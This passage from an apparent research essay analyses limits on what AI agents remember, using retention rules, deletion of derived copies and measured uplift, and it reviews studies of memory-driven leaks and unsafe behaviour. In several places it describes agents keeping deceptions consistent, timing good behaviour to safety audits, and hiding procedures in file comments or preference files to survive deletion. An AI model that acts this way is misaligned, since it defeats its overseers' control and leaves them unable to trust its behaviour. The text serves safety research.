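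Overlapping items need a second kind of test. Removing only the checklist or only the script can hide what each contributes, but the tester can reveal it by starting with neither in the store and adding one at a time. Adding items one at a time misses those that work only in combination, which removal catches. A careful tester therefore has to do both, which roughly doubles the amount of testing.

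The results of sorting also go out of date as new, unsorted text is added to the store. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that developers had modified 67% of the context files for Claude Code more than once, with a median of about a day between changes. A typical change added 57 words and deleted far fewer. At least one file in the sample contains an instruction for agents to update it whenever they learn something that future tasks might need.

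### Copies that survive

One technique can sit in a factual note, in the log of the session where the agent discovered it, in a summary of that log and in a script. Suppose that a filter catches each copy with probability r, and that its misses are independent. The probability that at least one of k copies survives is then:

1 − r^k

With r = 0.9, the chance that the filter misses at least one copy is 27% (1 − 0.729) for three copies and 34% for four. To reduce the risk for four copies to 5%, the filter would have to catch 98.7% of all copies.

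A filter that misses one copy is likely to miss others with the same wording. In the extreme case, where it catches either all three copies or none, the technique survives 10% of the time instead of 27%. But when it does survive, all three copies remain, and rerunning the same filter as a check won't reveal them.

Most studies of leftover copies deal with facts, and they suggest that copies usually remain after the original is removed. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model summarize the conversations and extract facts from them. They then made the original messages permanently unreadable. The model's summaries and extracted facts still contained 60 of the secrets in full and recognizable traces of another seven.

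Skills can also remain after their sources are deleted or corrected. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems after someone had deleted or corrected a source item, or after a tool had changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items, including summaries, saved results and skills, remained available to the agent. Similarly, removing information from ChatGPT's memory summaries may not delete it from the chat history, according to *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026).

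Asking the agent to forget doesn't solve this. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, inserted 135 requests to forget something into long simulated conversations. To pass, a system had to lose the requested information, withstand attempts to extract it and keep unrelated facts. No system passed on more than 1.5% of the requests. Requests to delete a whole category, such as everything medical, were among the hardest, and a rule against procedures requires that kind of deletion. Several systems had no way to delete on request and stored the request as one more message. By contrast, with one model, the memory software LangMem deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address.

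An owner can catch more copies by recording which items the agent used to write each new one, then deleting everything that descends from the unwanted source. When Ameur and colleagues counted only the three most similar texts as sources, 13 of the 71 secrets still left traces after deletion. None did when they counted everything the model had read while writing.

The stricter rule deletes far more than the secrets. Each summary or fact drew on about 180 messages on average, counting those it used through earlier summaries. If an item depends on f messages and the owner deletes a random share p of all messages, the item survives with probability of about:

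(1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of what the model had written. When the model wrote from only four messages at a time, the loss fell to 3.8%. In both cases, having the model rewrite the lost items from the surviving messages restored the quality of its answers.

Deleting everything derived from the three-hour repair session would also delete any preferences noted during it, such as the director's liking for short answers. Having a model rewrite the lost items from the remaining logs is also riskier for capabilities than for secrets, because the model may write the repair procedure down again if any of those logs shows it.

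Removing copies works better when the harness also monitors what the agent does with the material that remains. In all 88 cases that Shan and colleagues designed, agents could rebuild a deleted skill. Cleaning up six kinds of storage, and adding checks before the agent saved or used anything derived from the deleted skill, reduced that number to 10. All the harmless tasks in that test still succeeded. The logs may not need to be deleted, since redaction can remove the useful details and keep a record for auditors.

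### The laboratory's five items, sorted three ways

Suppose the laboratory wants its assistant to lose the ability to repair backups but still work the way the director likes. The assistant keeps the director's preference in a profile, the build flag in a file of notes, the repair log in an archive, and the checklist and script in a skills folder. If the laboratory sorts by place, it keeps the profile and notes and deletes the rest. If it sorts by content, it keeps preferences and facts. If it sorts by effect, it deletes whatever helps with backup repairs.

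| Item | By place | By content | By effect on backup repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director likes short answers | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| The build needs a certain flag | Keep | Keep as a fact, or delete as an instruction | Keep, unless the repair requires a build |
| Log of the three-hour repair | Delete | Split, since it contains several kinds of content | Delete |
| Seven-step checklist | Delete | Delete | Delete |
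| Repair script | Delete | Delete | Delete |

The three methods agree on the preference, the checklist and the script. For the last two, that agreement depends on testing overlapping items both ways. A tester who only removed items one at a time might keep the checklist, the script and the log.

The flag shows how much the decision to keep or delete an item depends on the task. A laboratory that tests only repairs will probably keep the flag, while one worried about what the assistant could build might have to delete it. Sorting by place or by content treats the flag the same way in both cases.

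Deleting the archived log also deletes anything the director said during the repair about how to write reports. A classifier could first copy those remarks into the profile, but it might also copy part of the repair.

The laboratory can combine the methods to avoid testing every item. It can have the harness store logs and skills separately from the start, copy any preferences out of both before deleting them, and then test the assistant once with everything that remains. If the assistant repairs backups more often than it does with an empty store, the remaining state still contains something that helps with the repair.

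## What would a limit on capability-bearing state achieve, and what would it cost?

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, an early argument for restricting agents' memory, DeChant (2025) warns that an agent's log of its own past creates four risks. The agent could keep a deception consistent over a long plan by looking up what it has done and told people. It could remember things about people that they want it to forget. It could learn when safety audits happen and behave well only then. It could also reuse an episode it never properly understood. For instance, a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbor may later enter the neighbor's apartment itself, not realizing that the owner had asked permission.

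These risks were mostly predictions in 2025. For deception, DeChant cites an experiment that put GPT-4 under pressure to break the law in a simulation. GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad to reason in. The scratchpad held notes on the current task, so the result is weak evidence about memory between sessions.

DeChant recommends four principles rather than a ban, because the same records let people monitor an agent and explain what it did. People should be able to read an agent's memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the memories should be separable from the rest of the system, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. Ordinary text files can meet the first three. Agents such as OpenClaw break the fourth, because they write and revise their own files.

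Most of the risks of keeping records come from the agent reading them, while the benefits come from people doing so. The laboratory could therefore keep its assistant's full logs in an archive that only auditors can open. A retention limit doesn't have to destroy anything, because records affect the agent's capability only if it can read them.

### Five possible rules

An owner could limit stored state by age, size, kind, subject or measured uplift.

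| Rule | What it removes | What personalization it spares |
|---|---|---|
| Age, such as nothing older than five sessions | Old items of every kind | Recent preferences; users have to repeat the rest |
| Size, such as at most 50 items | Whatever the software ranks lowest | Preferences that rank high enough |
| Kind, such as preferences only | Facts, logs, procedures and code | Nearly all of it, if the sorting works |
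| Subject, such as nothing from work on hacking or dangerous pathogens | Every kind of item from those fields | Nearly all of it, except for people who work in those fields |
| Measured uplift on dangerous test tasks | Items that help with those tasks | Nearly all of it |

Some software already supports the first three. OpenSearch, a search database that can store agents' memories, lets developers limit memories by age, number and type. One example in its documentation keeps up to 5,000 sessions for 90 days and caps long-term memory at 2,000 entries.

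### Forgetting by age

An age limit can restrict capabilities that build up over many sessions. Suppose that after n sessions, a store gives an agent this much uplift:

uplift = U × (1 − e^(−n/t))

U is the most the store could ever add, and t sets how slowly the agent learns. As an invented example, let U be 16 percentage points and t be 20 sessions. The uplift is then 10.1 points after 20 sessions and 15.2 after 60. If the harness deletes everything once it is five sessions old, the agent never has more than five sessions of learning to draw on, and the uplift stays at about 3.5 points:

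16 × (1 − e^(−5/20)) = 3.5

The same limit does little against things the agent learns quickly. If t is two sessions instead of 20, five sessions provide 14.7 of the 16 points. An owner who wants to keep the uplift below some value B can rearrange the formula to find the longest safe memory:

n = −t × ln(1 − B/U)

The agent in the original example would have to forget after two sessions (n = 2.7) to stay below two points. But an owner rarely knows t for a dangerous task. Learning can also come in jumps, as it did when the island agents discovered how to make new blocks.

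The calculation assumes that old information disappears. But just by tidying its notes, the laboratory's assistant could copy a four-session-old checklist into a new file, where it would count as new, and it could repeat this indefinitely. Expiry rules in current products have a similar gap. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would delete memories after 28 days so that they don't go stale. According to GitHub's documentation, the timer may restart whenever Copilot checks an entry and uses it successfully. That makes sense for keeping notes accurate, but it means the most useful entries may never expire.

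To close this gap, the harness could give each new item the date of the oldest item the agent read while writing it. This has the same drawback as deleting everything derived from an unwanted source. A note about the director's new phone number would expire almost at once if the assistant wrote it with an old file open.

### Limits on size and kind

Limiting the size of a store may not reduce capability. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026), an agent stored summaries of 100 household chores and then attempted 50 new ones. It completed 39 with no memory, 47 with all 100 summaries, and 48 or 49 when the store could hold only 50. Dropping the oldest summaries worked as well as the other rules for choosing which to drop.

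A size limit can even select for the records that make an agent more capable. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions about medical records. Software pruned the agent's store based on how often the agent retrieved each record and how well it performed when it did. The store shrank from 1,012 records to 248, while accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.9%. An agent that detects attacks on computer networks did just as well with 82 records as with 860. These results depended on knowing which answers were right. When a language model judged the answers instead, similar pruning slightly lowered the medical agent's accuracy.

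Hu and colleagues sort forgetting rules into those based on an item's age, how often the agent retrieves it, or its estimated importance. Only the rules based on age ignore usefulness. The design in *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) first removes stale items and merges related records, then deletes the items with the least estimated usefulness for their size. If the store is still too large, it speeds up the removal of sensitive items with little use. Such a rule could delete a personal detail about the director and keep the repair script.

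A limit by kind of state is better suited to keeping preferences, and one product already has something close to it. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) describes a switch that stops Copilot from storing or reading facts about a particular code repository. The switch doesn't affect users' preferences or delete facts already stored. Such a rule can fail to limit capability if state is sorted into the wrong kind or if copies of excluded state survive elsewhere. The rule also has to exclude facts, as this switch does, because one fact can be enough to make a task possible.

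### Limits on subject and measured uplift

A subject rule would affect few users, since most don't work on dangerous pathogens or software attacks. But dangerous procedures don't always come from work that looks dangerous. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and tells the agent to save the script as the standard convention. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent writes one that sends private settings to an outside address. A filter for hazardous subjects would probably classify both sessions as routine programming.

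Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. In 15 of them, saved skills caused harm in a new session of harmless tasks, although half of the tasks the agents had learned from were malicious. For one of the agents, screening skills for unsafe steps at both saving and retrieval cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%. This suggests that an owner should check what a stored procedure does as well as what it is about.

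A subject rule also wouldn't cover general skills. An agent can learn on harmless projects how to manage long jobs or recover from errors, and then use those skills in an attack. The rule would also deprive network defenders of most of the benefit of agent memory in their work. No experiment seems to have tested a subject rule against these problems.

A rule that limits measured uplift would target capability most directly. The owner could run an agent on dangerous test tasks with and without its store, as Li and colleagues did with skills on ordinary tasks, and block the store if the difference exceeded a threshold. Lin, Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026). At several points as agents learned to trade in simulated markets, they froze each agent's store and tested the agent on unseen episodes with the store on and off.

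Testing an item may not predict how it will affect other tasks. When the agents in this study proposed changes to their skills, the check before saving agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Stricter checks cut the share of harmful changes that got through from 12.4% to 6.2%, mainly by accepting fewer changes. One method's skills helped in markets like those it had learned from but hurt when conditions changed. These checks looked for improvements rather than dangers, but a safety rule needs the same kind of prediction. Someone would also have to keep testing each user's private store, which is expensive and intrusive.

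### Ways around any limit

An agent can recover a deleted capability by learning the same thing again, without anyone intending to evade the rule. The island agent that lost its throwing technique still got a block onto the highest point within its one-hour session. A retention limit also doesn't restrict how long a session lasts, so an agent that works for a week without a break can learn a great deal before anything is deleted.

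The agent may also find a ready-made procedure online, among the roughly two million public skills that Li and colleagues counted. DeChant argues that public information and skills will be hard to keep from any agent with internet access, while an agent's own history is the easiest information to withhold because it isn't published anywhere. Users can also restore what a limit removed. For example, a programmer tired of repeating instructions may save the agent's notes and paste them into the next session.

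The earlier formula for factual notes already allows for the chance p that the agent rediscovers something within a session. Let q be the chance that it finds it in a public source, and write k and s for its success rates with and without the information. If the two routes are independent, the limit lowers the success rate by:

reduction = (1 − p) × (1 − q) × (k − s)

In an invented example, a limit stops an agent from storing information that raises its success rate by 60 points. The agent rediscovers the information in 20% of sessions and finds it online in half of the rest, so the limit lowers its success rate by 24 points (0.8 × 0.5 × 60). If the agent could always find the information online, the limit wouldn't lower its success rate.

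Repeated attempts weaken the limit further when a single success is enough to cause harm. If every fresh session had a one-in-thirteen chance of making a discovery, as the island agents without notes did with the block-making rule, the probability that at least one of 30 sessions would make it is:

1 − (12/13)^30 = 91%

Resets offer much more protection when a task requires several discoveries. Suppose it needs three, each with the same independent chance. An agent that keeps notes can collect them one at a time, and has about a 75% chance (0.91³) of having all three after 30 sessions. An agent that forgets everything has to make all three in the same session, and has about a 1.4% chance of doing so at least once in 30 sessions.

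A limit can therefore restrict capabilities that depend on private information that is slow to discover, especially when an agent has to assemble it over many sessions. Examples are the layout of a private network and the quirks of one factory's control system. A limit can't restrict a known attack with a published guide, or anything that a strong model can work out in an afternoon.

### What users and owners would lose

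Agents that forget have to repeat their exploration. In Reddy's experiment, the agent took about 21 steps per new chore without memory and between 9.5 and 12 with it. The laboratory's assistant would face the same problem on a larger scale if it had to work out the three-hour backup repair every time.

Deleting an agent's stored state during a task can lengthen the work and cause mistakes. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) reports that immediately deleting all of an agent's past turns lengthened runs by 35% for one coding agent and 105% for another. When the software removed scattered pieces of text instead of whole turns, the agents sometimes mistook the fragments for damage to the code and tried to repair it. An owner who enforces a limit should therefore remove whole items and leave a notice that they are gone.

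The agent would also lose corrections. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a stored fact that a version number must match in three places, and where they are. An agent that reads this fact can update all three together. If the fact expires, the agent may change only one and break the software in a way developers have already had to fix. Under a five-session limit, users might have to correct the same mistake every few sessions.

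A careful limit can improve an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues' medical agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with a fixed set of 100 good records, but only 13.0% when it saved every attempt, because it copied its own mistakes. Removing bad records helps the owner and the user, but it also makes the agent more capable.

A limit on capability-bearing state would mostly harm the agent's work. A rule that lets the agent keep preferences would preserve most of what makes an assistant feel personal, although how much users value this varies with how well the model uses them. People who rely on an agent for long projects would lose far more than those who want a restaurant recommendation.

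### When memory of harmless work makes an agent less safe

There is a separate reason to limit memory. In two 2026 studies, agents behaved less safely after storing the results of harmless work.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models build up stored workflows from ordinary web tasks or household chores. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the share the agents carried out, called the attack success rate. On a set of harmful browser tasks, this rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It rose in all 21 combinations of the seven models and three benchmarks.

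In a further test where agents updated their memories as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was only 38% when the experimenters replaced the stored experience with additional instructions of the same length, so the extra text didn't cause the rise. Retrieving more memories also made GPT-4o less safe, although each one was harmless. This fits DeChant's suggestion that a collection of remembered episodes could act like the example prompts people use to bypass a model's safety training.

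An attack succeeds only if the agent is both willing to attempt it and able to complete it:

attack success rate = share attempted × success rate on attempts

If an agent attempts 40% of harmful requests and succeeds at half of those, its attack success rate is 20%. The rate would rise to 30% if the agent attempted 60% of requests and still succeeded at half, or if it still attempted 40% but succeeded at three-quarters. A higher attack success rate alone therefore isn't enough to conclude that memory made the agent more capable.

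Zhao and colleagues mainly attribute the unsafe responses to the agent's greater willingness to act. Their stored workflows are all examples of carrying out tasks, which makes the agent more likely to act than refuse. But when they examined responses that had changed from safe to unsafe, they found that some stored items had helped the agent produce output in the right format, which is a gain in ability. Formatting was the main cause in 5% of these cases for GPT-4o on the browser tasks, but in 26.5% on household tasks. A clearer test would count refusals and failed attempts separately.

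Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm, but it also made GPT-4o complete fewer harmless tasks. For this problem, removing workflows may be better than adding refusals to them, though the study didn't compare the two.

The second study, *Remembering More, Risking More* by Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), examines careless handling of information. Its main agents were office assistants for a medical practice, a university registrar and employees of the energy company Enron. The experimenters saved each assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and tested every version with the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content came from the stored material. In one example, an assistant uses details from another patient's records to answer a diabetic patient's question about medication.

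In the medical and university settings, violation rates rose to between 30% and 50% as memories accumulated in systems that searched widely through old material. They often stayed between 10% and 20% for a system limited to recent interactions. The trend mostly held when the experimenters shuffled the order of interactions, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its sequence. These rates aren't estimates of how often such failures happen in practice, because the experimenters chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot test. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend, with lower violation rates. The measure also leaves out cases where memory made an answer safer, so it doesn't give the net effect.

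Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that keep their memories in ordinary files. The agents had saved notes on routine programming jobs that could expose passwords and other credentials. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes and asked the agents to repeat the jobs. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and platform. With only 20 test jobs, each exposure changes the rate by five percentage points, so the exact rates are uncertain.

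In these failures, an agent can access sensitive information and fails to withhold it, which doesn't require it to become more capable or more willing to cause harm. An age limit on memories could help, as the results for recent-only memory suggest. Keeping only preferences might not, because a patient's preferences can be private too. The harness could instead check retrieved material before the model answers. One such check caught at least 97% of violations in the medical and university tests, but its overall scores imply that around half of its alarms were false.

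### What an agent that keeps only preferences could claim

A rise in the agent's willingness weakens any safety case that depends on the agent refusing, but it doesn't undermine an inability argument, which doesn't rely on refusals. Keeping only preferences also helps an inability argument by making the store easier to test. The developer no longer has to imagine every procedure and fact the agent might collect over six months. It can measure the agent without a store, add a margin for what preferences might contribute, and check the result with realistic preference files.

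The claim would hold only if the test gave the agent the same internet access, session length and number of attempts as it would have in use. Deleting an agent's old notes won't help if a fresh agent can complete the dangerous task with a public skill. The claim would also need to exclude tasks such as manipulating the user, where personal details are part of the capability. The limit offers little protection against a determined attacker, who can keep procedures on another computer and give them back to the agent.

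The claim is stronger for harm that an agent must plan by itself over many sessions. An agent that can't read its past work can't easily learn the pattern of safety audits or remember which false story it told last month. But this holds only if the agent has nowhere else to leave notes. An assistant that can edit files on the laboratory's server could leave itself a reminder in a comment, and one that writes its own preference file could record an entire procedure there as one of the director's preferences.

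The developer could close that last route by replacing free text with a fixed menu of preferences. Twenty settings with four options each hold 40 bits, about as much as five characters of ordinary text, which is too little to store a repair checklist. The menu could still record that the director likes short answers, but it could record a peanut allergy only if someone had included that option.
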